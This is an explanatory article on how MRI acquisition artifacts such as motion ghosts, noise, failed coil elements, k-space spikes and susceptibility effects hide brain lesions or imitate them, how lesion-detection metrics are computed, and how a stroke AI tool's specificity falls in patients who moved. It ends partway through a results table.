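# How imaging artifacts affect medical AI, and why models mistake artifacts for lesions

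## MRI scans, artifacts and how lesion detectors are scored

An artifact is a feature of a medical image that comes from how the scanner acquired the image, not from the patient's anatomy. A lesion is a region of tissue that disease or injury has changed, such as a bleed, a tumor or an infarct (tissue that has died because its blood supply failed). The two can look alike. Moratal, Vallés-Luch and colleagues (2008) warn in *k-Space tutorial*, a teaching paper on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), that even an artifact of a few pixels can be mistaken for disease.

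Artifacts can mislead artificial intelligence (AI) models that search scans for lesions in two ways. An artifact can hide a lesion, so that the model misses it, or the model can report the artifact itself as a lesion. Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial tool on the brain scans of people with suspected stroke. *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI* includes images of both errors in patients who moved. The tool marked bleeding in an 83-year-old woman who had none, and it missed a tiny fresh infarct in a 97-year-old man. Single cases like these cannot show whether an artifact caused the error, since a model might miss so small an infarct even in a clean scan. Researchers have to compare error rates across many scans to determine the cause.

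### How a scanner builds the image

An MRI scanner does not record a picture directly. It holds the patient in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses, and picks up the faint signals that hydrogen nuclei in the body give off in return. The scanner stores these signals in k-space, a grid in which each cell stands for one spatial frequency, meaning one pattern of evenly spaced stripes across the whole image. Cells near the center of the grid stand for broad stripes, and cells near the edge stand for fine ones. The value in a cell sets how strong its stripes are and where they start. A Fourier transform, the mathematical operation that adds up all the stripe patterns, then produces the image. Leaving out a scaling factor, the sum is

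$$I(x,y)=\sum_{k_x}\sum_{k_y} S(k_x,k_y)\,e^{2\pi i\,(k_x x+k_y y)}$$

where $S(k_x,k_y)$ is the measured value in one k-space cell and the size of $I(x,y)$ is the brightness at one point of the image. Every measurement appears in the sum for every point. If something corrupts a single cell, the error spreads as stripes over the entire picture. Photography has no equivalent: a speck of dust on a camera sensor spoils one spot and leaves the rest alone.

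Filling the grid takes time because the scanner usually collects k-space one line after another. Within a line, samples are only microseconds apart, so the patient is effectively still. The scanner collects the next line after another radio pulse, one "repetition time" later. The image axis that corresponds to this slower, line-by-line sampling is the phase-encoding direction. In *An Exploration of Motion‐Sampling Interactions in 3D MRI for Neuroimaging*, Schauman, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) scanned volunteers' heads in three dimensions with a repetition time of 8 milliseconds. At that rate, the 25,600 lines in their grid take about three minutes and 25 seconds to collect. The stroke scans in the study by Krag and colleagues took roughly three minutes per image type.

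The Fourier transform gives a correct image only if the patient stays in one position throughout the scan. If the patient turns their head halfway through, part of the grid holds data from one position and part from another, and no single image fits both. This causes blurring or ghosting, in which faint copies of the anatomy appear displaced, mostly along the phase-encoding direction.

Two patients who move equally far for equally long can end up with very different scans, because the severity of the artifacts depends heavily on when the movement happens. The center of k-space carries the general contrast of the image and the outer cells carry edges and fine detail, so an error near the center does more damage. In *Motion Artefacts in MRI*, Zaitsev, Maclaren and Herbst (2015) simulated a single sudden head turn of 10 degrees and found that the effect was negligible when it affected only an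 eighth of the lines, at the outer edge of k-space. Schauman and colleagues kept the share of data collected in the wrong pose at 10 percent and changed only when the movement happened. In an ordinary line-by-line scan, the artifacts grew as the movement got closer to the middle of the scan, when the scanner was collecting the central lines. Some scanners instead collect k-space along spokes that all pass through the center, and there the timing changes the direction of the artifacts more than their severity. Electrical noise, a faulty receiving antenna, and metal or gas near the tissue also corrupt the signal, each differently.

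### FLAIR, DWI and SWI

One MRI examination usually contains several image types, which the scanner produces by changing the timing and strength of its pulses. Three of these types matter most for brain lesions.

FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) suppresses the signal from the clear fluid in and around the brain, so bright lesions next to it stand out. *MR Imaging in Neurocritical Care* lists detecting subtle white matter changes and swelling among FLAIR's uses. DWI (diffusion-weighted imaging) measures the random movement of water molecules. Water moves less freely in a fresh infarct, so the infarct shows up bright, which makes DWI the central image type in suspected stroke.

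Doctors use susceptibility-weighted imaging (SWI), or an older method called T2*-weighted imaging, to find large hemorrhages and microbleeds, which appear as dark spots 2 to 10 millimeters across. The iron in old and new blood products disturbs the magnetic field around it and wipes out the signal, leaving a dark area larger than the bleed itself. Blood vessels in cross-section and deposits of iron or calcium look much the same as microbleeds, as Bogdanov, Rudravaram and colleagues (2026) note in *A geometric-to-neural cascade for cerebral microbleed detection in susceptibility-weighted MRI*. SWI also takes a long time to acquire, which *Current approaches and advances in the imaging of stroke* lists as a key limitation because uncomfortable patients move.

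### What a lesion model takes in and puts out

A lesion model takes in one or more finished images as grids of brightness values. The cells of a 3D grid are called voxels. The model does not usually receive the k-space data, so it has no record of which lines the scanner collected while the patient was moving.

A lesion detector can give three kinds of output. Some models give a yes or no for the whole scan, such as whether it shows a bleed. Others mark the location of each suspected lesion with a point or a box. Segmentation models outline the lesion by classifying every voxel as part of it or not. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations from a consortium of 73 experts, treats all three as classification at different scales. A single product can combine them. The stroke tool that Krag and colleagues tested takes DWI, FLAIR and SWI (or T2*) images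 as input and marks any findings, and a single finding is enough to give the whole scan a label.

A lesion detector's yes or no nearly always comes from a graded score, often between 0 and 1, and a threshold that turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags a scan that scores 0.51 but not one that scores 0.49. Lowering the threshold catches more lesions but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. A score of 0.7 can be read as a 70 percent chance of a lesion only if someone has checked the model's scores against real outcomes and found that they match.

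### Sensitivity, specificity and false positives

The basic measures come from four counts. This table uses invented numbers for a model that reads 200 scans, 40 of which show a bleed.

| Invented example | Bleed present (40 scans) | No bleed (160 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the scan | 36 true positives | 24 false positives |
| Model does not flag the scan | 4 false negatives | 136 true negatives |

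Sensitivity is the share of cases with a lesion that the model flags, here 36 out of 40, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of cases without a lesion that the model does not flag, here 136 out of 160, or 0.85. An artifact that hides a lesion adds a false negative and lowers sensitivity. An artifact that the model mistakes for a lesion adds a false positive and lowers specificity. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold, and the model flags only 30 of the scans with a bleed and 8 of those without. Sensitivity falls to 0.75 and specificity rises to 0.95, although the model is the same.

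The chance that a flag is correct depends on how common bleeds are, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. In the table, 36 of 60 flags are correct. If only 10 scans in 1,000 showed a bleed, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 9 correct flags and about 149 false ones. Small drops in specificity therefore matter a lot when lesions are rare.

The microbleed detector by Bogdanov and colleagues first searched 30 scans by brightness and shape and found 11,424 suspicious dark spots, of which 787 were microbleeds. A neural network then scored a small cube around each spot and kept those at 0.5 or above, which included 733 microbleeds and 1,157 false positives. A second network rechecked these spots with the same threshold. It cut the false positives to 269 but also discarded 173 microbleeds, so specificity rose from 0.891 to 0.975 and sensitivity fell from 0.931 to 0.712.

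Despite a specificity of 0.975, about one in three of the spots that the finished system reported was not a bleed, an average of nine false marks per scan. The specificity is high because the initial search picked out more than 10,000 harmless spots for the networks to reject, and a search that picked out more of them could raise it further. The sensitivity leaves out any microbleeds that the initial search missed.

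For models that mark locations, Maier-Hein and colleagues reject specificity because it requires a count of true negatives, and nobody can count the places in a brain where a model correctly marked nothing. Researchers usually report the average number of false positives per scan instead, alongside sensitivity. This number distinguishes models with similar sensitivity. *Cerebral small vessel disease lesion segmentation methods*, a systematic review, lists one microbleed detector with a sensitivity of 0.93 and 2.74 false positives per scan, and another with a sensitivity of 0.94 and 56 false positives per scan. The test sets differed in size, but the choice of scans probably doesn't explain such a large gap, and a radiologist would notice the difference within minutes.

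Scores also depend on whether a study counts patients or lesions. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Deep Learning in Detecting Cerebral Microbleeds*, pooled published results and found a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.86 per patient, against 0.96 and 0.98 per lesion. The two pairs of figures come from different studies, so the unit of counting may not explain the whole gap, but it would produce a gap even if the studies were the same. A model that wrongly marks 2 percent of harmless dark spots has a per-lesion specificity of 0.98. In a healthy brain with 100 such spots, it will usually mark at least one, and the patient then counts as a false positive.

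Counting results per scan can hide a missed lesion and a false positive at the same time. If a model misses a real bleed on the left side of the brain and marks an artifact on the right, the scan still gets the label "bleed" and counts as a true positive.

### AUC

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the invented example, the 40 scans with a bleed and the 160 without form 6,400 pairs. If the scan with the bleed scores higher in 5,888 of them, the AUC is 0.92.

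The AUC depends only on how a model ranks scans, so it may not reflect a serious effect of artifacts. Suppose a scanner fault raises every score in a batch by 0.2. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a hospital that uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 would now flag every healthy scan that would otherwise have scored between 0.3 and 0.5. A stable AUC is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust to artifacts unless the study also reports errors at the threshold in use.

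### Dice scores for outlines

For models that draw outlines, the standard measure is the Dice score, the overlap between the model's region $X$ and the region $Y$ that a human expert drew:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|X\cap Y|}{|X|+|Y|}$$

The vertical bars stand for a number of voxels. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. It suits large, single structures such as organs, where false alarms barely affect it. Suppose an organ fills 100,000 voxels and a model outlines a region of the same size that shares 97,000 voxels with it. The Dice score is 0.97. Now suppose the model also marks five false lesions of 20 voxels each, which could change a patient's treatment. If the calculation includes those voxels, the score falls only to 0.9695. If the study scores the organ separately, the score does not fall at all.

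Missed lesions can also have little effect on the Dice score. If a patient has one lesion of 5,000 voxels and two of 20 voxels each, a model that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the others scores 0.996, despite finding only one of the three lesions. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model that finds only one of three structures gets a higher Dice score than a model that finds all three but outlines them less exactly.

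One remedy is to count whole lesions instead of voxels. *TimeLesSeg* (2026), a method for outlining multiple sclerosis lesions, reports a lesion-wise Dice score alongside the ordinary one. A predicted lesion counts as a match if it shares even one voxel with a real lesion. Otherwise it is a false positive, and a real lesion that no prediction overlaps is a false negative. This rule is lenient, but it makes small false alarms visible in the score.

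Scans without lesions cause a separate problem. If neither the expert nor the model outlines anything, the formula divides zero by zero. If the model outlines a single stray voxel, the score is 0, the same as for a large false tumor. Testing only on scans with lesions avoids this problem but leaves out the scans in which every mark is a false alarm.

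## How motion, noise and coil faults hide lesions or imitate them

To a lesion model, artifacts and lesions are both patches of voxels that are brighter or darker than their surroundings. An artifact's cause determines the patch's size and position, and whether it is bright or dark. For most causes, a short formula describes the change. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) benchmarks pretrained models on clean brain scans corrupted with several of these formulas. On its brightness scale, which runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the maximum), a faint lesion might be 0.10 brighter than the surrounding tissue.

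### Motion

When a patient shifts position, each stripe pattern in k-space keeps its strength, but its starting point changes. Suppose the head has moved by a distance $d(k_y)$ along the phase-encoding direction by the time the scanner collects line $k_y$. The scanner then records

$$S'(k_x,k_y)=S(k_x,k_y)\,e^{-2\pi i\,k_y\,d(k_y)}$$

If the distance were the same for every line, the whole picture would shift, but when it varies, the stripes no longer fit together. A movement of 2 millimeters displaces a pattern that repeats every 4 millimeters by half a cycle, so its bright bands land where the dark ones belong. The same movement displaces a pattern that repeats every 100 millimeters by only a fiftieth of a cycle. A small movement can therefore smear out a 4-millimeter lesion while leaving the outline of the brain intact. Larger movements also disturb the broad patterns at the center of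 k-space, which degrades the whole picture.

Blur hides lesions by spreading their signal over more voxels. If a small bright spot becomes twice as wide in both directions of a slice, its peak falls to about a quarter, so a contrast of 0.10 drops to 0.025. The amount of blur depends on the scan settings as well as on the patient. *Geometric accuracy of the MR imaging techniques in the presence of motion* reports measurements on a moving test object. The width of the blur grew from 5.1 to 8.6 millimeters when phase encoding ran along the movement, but only from 5.0 to 6.3 millimeters when it ran across the movement.

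The effect of motion also depends on the order in which the scanner collects the lines. In simulations by Zaitsev and colleagues, a slow, steady drift did less damage to a line-by-line scan than to a photograph with an equally long exposure. Neighboring lines came from nearly the same position, so the errors changed gradually across k-space. The same drift produced clear ghosts when the scanner covered k-space in two interleaved passes, because neighboring lines then came from noticeably different positions. Real patients rarely drift so smoothly. When Schauman and colleagues used realistic head motion, at least two reviewers saw blurring in 19 of 20 images and ghosting in 9 of the 10 line-by-line scans.

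### Ghosts from periodic movement

Breathing, heartbeats and the pulsing of fluid around the brain repeat at regular intervals, so they disturb k-space lines at regular intervals too. A simplified case shows where the ghosts come from. Suppose the scanner records every R-th line at only a fraction $a$ of its proper strength. The resulting image equals the correct one minus a fraction $(1-a)$ of an image built from every R-th line alone. An image built from so few lines contains R evenly spaced copies of the anatomy, each at 1/R of full brightness, and one of these copies coincides with the original. If the field of view (the width that the image covers) is $L$, the result is

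$$I'(y)=\left(1-\frac{1-a}{R}\right)I(y)\;-\;\frac{1-a}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R-1} I\!\left(y-\frac{jL}{R}\right)$$

Ghosts that leave the image at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. With R = 3 and $a$ = 0.45, each ghost has a weight of 0.55/3, or 0.18, against 0.82 for the main image. In a 240-millimeter field of view, the ghosts are 80 millimeters apart. Mielcarz and colleagues varied $a$ from 0.70 to 0.45 with R fixed at 3, which gives ghost weights from 0.10 to 0.18.

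The minus sign applies when the central line is among the weakened ones. The ghost still looks bright on black air, because the image shows only the size of the result, not its sign, but on tissue it subtracts and leaves a dark patch. If the central line keeps its full strength, the ghosts can add to the tissue instead. The same disturbance can therefore imitate a bright infarct in one scan and a dark bleed in another. A structure with a brightness of 1 can change the tissue under its ghost by up to 0.18, nearly twice the contrast of the faint lesion.

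Zaitsev and colleagues count two copies if the disturbance affects every second line and four if it affects every fourth, which agrees with the formula if the main image counts as a copy. R = 2 is common in echo-planar imaging, the fast method behind most DWI. This method collects many lines after a single pulse and reads alternate lines in opposite directions, so a slight mismatch between the directions alters every second line. *Automated quality control of small animal MR neuroimaging data* describes the resulting ghost, which appears half a field of view away from the anatomy.

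Mielcarz and colleagues acknowledge that scaling the lines only approximates real movement, because it does not follow the patient's position over time. But it predicts the spacing of ghosts well. If a heart beats every 0.9 seconds and the scanner collects one line every 30 milliseconds, the disturbance repeats every 30 lines. The ghosts then lie a thirtieth of the field of view apart, or about 8.5 voxels in an image 256 voxels wide. Pai, Boutet and colleagues (2025) give the same rule in *Differentiating CSF flow artifacts from pathology*, a review of artifacts from cerebrospinal fluid (CSF). The distance between ghosts grows with the image size, the repetition time and the number of times the scanner repeats each line to average it, and it shrinks as the pulse slows.

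In one FLAIR image of a 13-year-old with headaches, pulsing fluid at the base of the skull produced a bright band across the picture. In a 35-year-old with back pain, a similar band covered a vertebra and made it hard to assess.

Moving fluid can also look too bright or too dark at its true location. FLAIR darkens fluid with a preparatory pulse, but fluid that flows into the slice after the pulse stays bright, often in the third and fourth ventricles, two of the brain's fluid-filled chambers. On other image types, fluid that leaves the slice between two pulses gives no signal and looks dark. Radiologists can also mistake a lesion for flow. Pai and colleagues show a small dark metastasis in a 6-year-old, in a narrow fluid passage where a reader could have dismissed it as flow.

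Head motion can have the same effect on solid tissue. If the head moves between the pulses that prepare the signal, some tissue receives the wrong combination of pulses and appears too bright or dark. Zaitsev and colleagues note that these contrast changes can occur without visible ghosting, particularly in scans that collect the whole image after one pulse, so an image that looks sharp may still contain a false bright or dark patch.

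### Noise

Thermal noise comes from the patient's body and the receiving electronics. The scanner measures each signal as a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part, and noise enters both parts. The image shows the size of that number, so the noisy brightness is

$$I_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{(I+\sigma\varepsilon_1)^2+(\sigma\varepsilon_2)^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is called the Rician model, after the distribution that Gudbjartsson and Patz (1995), in *The Rician distribution of noisy MRI data*, described for these images.

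In bright tissue, noise scatters the measured brightness almost evenly around its true value. In black regions, squaring makes every error positive, so the average reading rises to about 1.25 times the noise level and dark lesions look brighter than they are. At a noise level of 0.10, a microbleed with no signal reads about 0.13 on average. Its contrast with surrounding tissue of brightness 0.50 falls from 0.50 to about 0.38, before counting the random scatter.

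The contrast-to-noise ratio measures how far a lesion stands out from that scatter:

$$\text{CNR}=\frac{|I_{\text{lesion}}-I_{\text{surroundings}}|}{\sigma}$$

The faint lesion has a ratio of 5 when the noise level is 0.02 and a ratio of 1 when it is 0.10. At a ratio of 1, an observer can learn very little from a single voxel, because random scatter is as large as the lesion's contrast. A large lesion is still detectable because the errors in its voxels partly cancel when averaged. Averaging over $n$ voxels with independent noise raises the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, as the table shows for a lesion with a contrast of 0.10.

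| Noise level | Ratio in one voxel | Averaged over 4 voxels | Averaged over 100 voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

At the highest noise level, the 100-voxel lesion is still obvious and the 4-voxel lesion is doubtful. Noise also imitates small lesions far more often than large ones. A 1.2-liter brain contains 1.2 million voxels of one cubic millimeter. If the noise follows a bell curve, it brightens about 1 voxel in 740 by three standard deviations or more, which produces roughly 1,600 bright specks in one healthy brain. A detector strict enough to ignore nearly all of them may also miss a lesion of one or two voxels.

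Small lesions also lose contrast because they share voxels with healthy tissue. An infarct 2 millimeters thick fills only 40 percent of the depth of a 5-millimeter slice, so a contrast of 0.10 falls to 0.04. In *Sensitivity of Diffusion-Weighted STEAM MRI and EPI-DWI to Infratentorial Ischemic Stroke* (2016), Khalil, Hohenhaus and colleagues compared slice thicknesses in 57 patients with a suspected stroke in the brainstem or cerebellum. Readers marked 71 infarcts on echo-planar DWI with 2.5-millimeter slices and 58 with 5-millimeter slices. The thin slices had a lower signal-to-noise ratio, 79 against 113, but the gain in contrast apparently outweighed the extra noise.

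Noise also makes other artifacts more dangerous. *Are Movement Artifacts in Magnetic Resonance Imaging a Real Problem?* warns that motion is most likely to mislead readers when the signal is weak or the lesion is small.

### Faulty coil elements

Clinical scanners usually receive the signal through 4 to 32 coil elements, according to *Spherical Deconvolution of Multichannel Diffusion MRI Data with Non-Gaussian Noise Models*. Each element is most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. One common way to combine them is the root sum of squares. If $M(r)$ is the signal from the tissue at position $r$ and $C_j(r)$ is the sensitivity of element $j$ there, the image is

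$$I(r)=\sqrt{\sum_j |C_j(r)\,M(r)|^2}=|M(r)|\sqrt{\sum_j |C_j(r)|^2}$$

If a coil element that supplies a share $p$ of the total squared sensitivity at some position fails, the brightness there falls to $\sqrt{1-p}$ of its former value. Close to the element, where it might supply 80 percent, about 45 percent of the signal remains. On the far side of the head, where it might supply 5 percent, 97 percent remains. The fault therefore produces a broad shadow with soft edges.

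The shadow dims lesions as well as healthy tissue. The faint lesion's contrast falls from 0.10 to 0.045, but the noise in bright tissue stays about the same, so at a noise level of 0.02 the contrast-to-noise ratio drops from 5 to 2.2. Software that evens out the brightness afterwards can make the picture look normal, but it amplifies the noise along with the signal and leaves the ratio at 2.2. A small lesion near the dead element may be impossible to recover. The shadow is too wide and gradual to resemble a small lesion. It is more likely to make the unaffected side of the brain look too bright by comparison, which on FLAIR could suggest widespread white matter disease.

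The number of coil elements also affects how dark a lesion can look. Aja-Fernández, Vegas-Sánchez-Ferrero and Tristán-Vega note that the right noise model depends on the coil configuration and how the scanner processes the data, so the Rician formula does not fit every image. With one element, the average reading in a black region is 1.25 times the element's noise level. With eight elements, independent noise and a root-sum-of-squares combination, it rises to about 3.9 times that level, which makes it harder to see that a microbleed is truly dark.

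Hospitals may not notice a failed coil element for weeks. Nelson, Mylostna and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks to detect such faults. Their paper, *Towards Real-Time RF Coil Failure Recognition Using Deep Transfer Learning*, shows two abdominal images with no obvious difference in quality, although the coil used for one had failed its signal-to-noise test. Hospitals run these tests weekly or monthly, and in every case the group collected, at least a month had passed since the coil's last successful test. During such a gap, an AI model would keep receiving scans with a weakened signal, and nobody would know to distrust its results.

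### Bias fields

A bias field also changes brightness gradually, but it can occur with working equipment, because the radio field and the sensitivity of the coils are never perfectly even. The usual model multiplies the image by a smooth function, $I'(r)=B(r)\,I(r)$. Mielcarz and colleagues used a field that is brightest at the center and falls off toward the edges:

$$B=1-\lambda\,(u^2+v^2+w^2)$$

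Here $u$, $v$ and $w$ are distances from the center as fractions of the image's size along each axis, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. At the mildest setting, $\lambda = 0.6$, brightness falls to 85 percent at the middle of each outer face and to 55 percent in the corners.

Suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.60 and a lesion has a brightness of 0.70. Where the field multiplies brightness by 0.85, the lesion appears at about 0.60, the same as healthy tissue at the center of the image. The healthy tissue next to it appears at 0.51, so a model that compares nearby voxels can still find the lesion. But a model that has learned to treat a certain absolute brightness as abnormal may miss it, and may flag healthy tissue in the brightest part of the field.

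### Stripes from k-space spikes

Brief radio interference or unstable hardware can add a false, very large value to a single k-space cell. The spike adds a stripe pattern of strength $A$ to the whole image:

$$I'(r)=\left|\,I(r)+A\,e^{2\pi i\,k_0\cdot r}\right|$$

The position $k_0$ of the bad cell sets the direction and spacing of the stripes. A spike 10 cells from the center puts 10 stripes across the field of view, or one every 24 millimeters if the image is 240 millimeters wide. A spike 60 cells from the center puts a stripe every 4 millimeters. Several spikes produce crossing stripes, which radiologists call a herringbone pattern.

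Mielcarz and colleagues added two spikes to each scan, with a height between 0.45 and 1.05 times the largest value in k-space. That value, normally at the center, represents the average brightness of the image. If the average is 0.20, the weakest setting produces stripes that raise and lower the brightness by 0.09, close to the contrast of the faint lesion. A dark stripe can almost completely cancel a bright lesion, and the patch where two bright stripes cross can look like a lesion.

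Longer-lasting interference can instead leave a "zipper," a line of alternating bright and dark dots across the image. The trade outlet AuntMinnieEurope lists several possible causes, including an unshielded medical device, a flickering light bulb and a scanner-room door that is not fully closed.

### Susceptibility artifacts and false bleeds

Materials differ in their magnetic susceptibility, meaning how strongly they become magnetized in the scanner. Where gas, bone, metal and soft tissue meet, the magnetic field becomes uneven, and hydrogen nuclei within the same voxel give off signals at slightly different frequencies. The signals drift out of step and cancel. If the frequencies spread evenly over a range $\Delta f$, the fraction of the signal left after an echo time $T_E$ (the delay between the pulse and the measurement) is

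$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi\,\Delta f\,T_E)}{\pi\,\Delta f\,T_E}\right|$$

With an echo time of 20 milliseconds, typical for SWI, a spread of 25 hertz leaves 64 percent of the signal and a spread of 50 hertz leaves none. On a 3-tesla scanner, where hydrogen resonates at about 128 million hertz, 50 hertz corresponds to a field difference of only 0.4 parts per million.

SWI uses a long echo time to make this signal loss visible around the iron in old blood. *Clinical Value of Susceptibility Weighted Imaging of Brain Metastases* lists other causes, including oxygen-poor blood in veins, calcifications, tissue boundaries and metal implants. An air-filled sinus next to the brain can therefore wipe out the signal by the same mechanism as a bleed, and nothing in the resulting dark patch itself identifies it as an artifact.

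van der Eerden, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2021), in *The radiological interpretation of possible microbleeds*, followed 31 patients with moderate or severe head injuries. Software proposed suspicious spots on SWI three weeks after the injury, and neuroradiologists graded 173 of them as possible microbleeds. At 26 weeks, with both scans available for comparison, they judged that 93 of the 173 corresponded to no microbleed and only 27 to a definite one. Artifacts explained 39 of the 93 changes, and the readers attributed another 39 to their own misinterpretation. Not all 93 spots were necessarily false. In three cases an artifact hid the spot completely on one of the two scans, and in seven the bleed itself had probably changed. Still, experienced readers could often not tell from one scan whether a faint dark spot was blood.

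Signal loss can also hide a lesion. *Practical guidance to identify and troubleshoot suboptimal DSC-MRI results*, a guide to scans that measure blood flow with an injected contrast agent, describes a patient whose dental braces made the images unreadable. In another patient, signal loss near the base of the skull removed half of the lesion's voxels in one slice.

The same uneven field affects DWI differently. Echo-planar imaging uses frequency to determine position, so tissue with the wrong frequency appears in the wrong place along the phase-encoding direction. The displacement in voxels is roughly the frequency error multiplied by the time taken to collect all the lines. For example, an error of 100 hertz and a collection time of 64 milliseconds give a shift of 6.4 voxels. Where the error varies from place to place, signal from several voxels can pile up in one, creating a bright spot that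 resembles a fresh infarct.

Khalil and colleagues measured how common these spots are near the base of the skull. Readers saw at least one infarct-like artifact inside the brain in 41 of the 57 patients on one echo-planar sequence and in 44 on the other. On a slower sequence called STEAM, which avoids echo-planar imaging, they saw such an artifact in only one patient.

The artifacts also caused missed strokes, because readers who expected false bright spots dismissed some real ones. Among the 45 patients with a confirmed stroke, readers missed six on thick echo-planar slices and three on thin ones. In seven of these nine misses, the infarct was visible but the reader mistook it for an artifact. Readers missed five strokes on STEAM images, none for that reason. STEAM had a much lower signal-to-noise ratio, 36, so noise seems to have replaced artifacts as a cause of missed lesions. The comparison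 may favor STEAM slightly, since the readers knew that the sequence produces few artifacts and may have trusted its images more.

*The Diagnostic Ability of rs-DWI to Detect Subtle Acute Infarction Lesion* compared standard DWI with a version that collects k-space in segments and distorts the image less. The segmented version revealed 113 small infarcts that standard DWI missed. Standard DWI also showed 19 suspicious spots that did not appear on the segmented version.

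### Telling an artifact from a lesion

Ghosts line up with their source along the phase-encoding direction. Pai and colleagues use this cue to interpret a bright spot in the third ventricle of a 16-year-old that could have passed for a growth. Faint bands in the neighboring brain lay in a straight line with the spot, which showed that moving fluid had caused it. A true cyst in a similar position in another patient had no such bands. If doubt remains, the operator can swap the phase-encoding direction with the other axis of the slice and repeat the scan. A ghost then moves, while a lesion stays where it was. Image files usually record the phase-encoding direction, but a model that receives only brightness values does not have this information.

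Regular spacing is another sign. If three bright patches have the same shape and lie exactly 80 millimeters apart, they are far more likely to be ghosts than lesions. Ghosts also cross anatomical borders and can appear in the air outside the head, where there can be no lesion. Radiologists dismiss these at once, but in tests by Mielcarz and colleagues, ghosts led a model that outlines brain tissue and tumors to mark regions outside the anatomy. Spacing is a weaker sign when only one copy falls on the brain and the others are too faint to see.

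Neighboring slices help distinguish microbleeds from blood vessels, which can both appear as dark spots on SWI. *A Two-Stage Localization and Refinement Neural Network Structure for Data-Efficient Microbleed Detection* notes that a microbleed occupies only a few adjacent slices, while a blood vessel continues through many. On T1-weighted images, another common MRI type, bright fluid can resemble fresh blood, but Pai and colleagues explain that the brightness fades from slice to slice if inflowing fluid causes it. A model that reads each slice separately cannot use either cue.

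The most general check is to look for the suspected lesion on another image type, because an artifact rarely looks the same in two separate scans. Blood that is bright on a T1-weighted image usually leaves a dark, enlarged spot on a T2*-weighted one, but inflowing fluid does not. However, a real lesion can also be missing from another image type. Microbleeds typically show up only on SWI and T2*-weighted images, and a fresh infarct can appear on DWI hours before it appears on FLAIR.

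For DWI, the most useful comparison is with the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) map, which the scanner calculates from images with different diffusion weighting. A fresh infarct is bright on DWI and dark on the ADC map. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-5 in Detecting and Localizing Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Gökçen, Kuşdoğan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on four DWI slices from each of 220 patients, half of whom had a stroke. The researchers deliberately withheld the ADC maps. GPT-5 flagged every stroke but also 18 of the 110 patients without one. In 12 of these false alarms, it described brightness around the cerebellum and brainstem as a fresh infarct, which the researchers attribute to susceptibility and pulsation artifacts. They did not repeat the test with the ADC maps, so the study cannot show how many of the errors the maps would have prevented.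 In two of the 18 false alarms, GPT-5's report made the diagnosis conditional on an ADC map.

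## Errors in brain scans of patients who moved

Krag and colleagues collected the MRI scans of 800 consecutive adults with suspected stroke at a Danish hospital to measure how motion affects a lesion detector in practice. The detector, Cerebriu's Apollo, labels each scan for fresh infarcts, bleeding and tumors. They excluded 25 patients because a required image type was missing, every image was unreadable, or Apollo could not process the scan. This left 775 patients, with an average age of 68. A neuroradiologist who could also see the referral and any earlier scans provided the reference answers, finding a fresh infarct in 216 patients, bleeding in 12 and a tumor or other mass in 20. The researchers compared both Apollo's labels and the hospital's original radiology reports with these answers.

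### How many patients moved

Two trainee radiologists from a group of five graded each scan independently. Both saw motion artifacts in 57 scans (7.4 percent), and at least one saw them in 191 (24.6 percent). The main analysis counts only the 57 scans in which both saw artifacts.

The gap between the two figures shows how subjective the grading is. The readers gave the same answer for 641 of the 775 scans, or 82.7 percent, but they would have agreed on 73.1 percent if each had marked motion at random at their average rate of 16 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.827 − 0.731)/(1 − 0.731), or about 0.36. The comparison group of 718 scans includes the 134 on which the readers disagreed. Because one reader noticed motion in each of those, the difference between the groups probably looks smaller than it is.

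Estimates from other hospitals vary just as widely. Krag and colleagues cite a study of 192 examinations that found motion artifacts in 8 percent of outpatients but 29 percent of inpatients and emergency patients. *AI in motion*, a study of how to train models for such scans, reports motion artifacts in up to a third of clinical MRI sequences (the separate image series in an examination). It also estimates that about 20 percent of examinations need a repeated scan because of motion. At the Danish hospital, 96 of the 775 examinations (12.4 percent) contained a repeated sequence.

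Patients with motion artifacts were older than those without (78 versus 67 years on average) and more often had weakness in an arm or leg (46 percent versus 21 percent). After accounting for other factors, each extra decade of age multiplied the odds of motion by 1.6, and limb weakness multiplied them by 2.4. A statistical model using such factors predicted motion with an AUC of 0.73 and might help hospitals choose patients for a shorter scan. Motion was also more common in patients with a fresh infarct (11 percent) than in those without one (6 percent).

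One reader checked all 2,484 sequences and found motion in 11.4 percent of the SWI and T2*-weighted sequences, which show blood, compared with 5.7 percent of FLAIR and 4.4 percent of DWI sequences. Krag and colleagues attribute the difference to longer scan times. Sequences with motion took an average of 210 seconds, compared with 175 seconds for those without.

### More false bleeding alarms

The tool's specificity for bleeding fell sharply in patients who had moved during the scan. The table compares this specificity with that of the tool's other labels and of the radiology reports.

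| Specificity | No agreed motion | Agreed motion |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool, bleeding | 88.0% (624/709) | 66.7% (36/54) |
| AI tool, infarcts | 88.6% (465/525) | 79.4% (27/34) |
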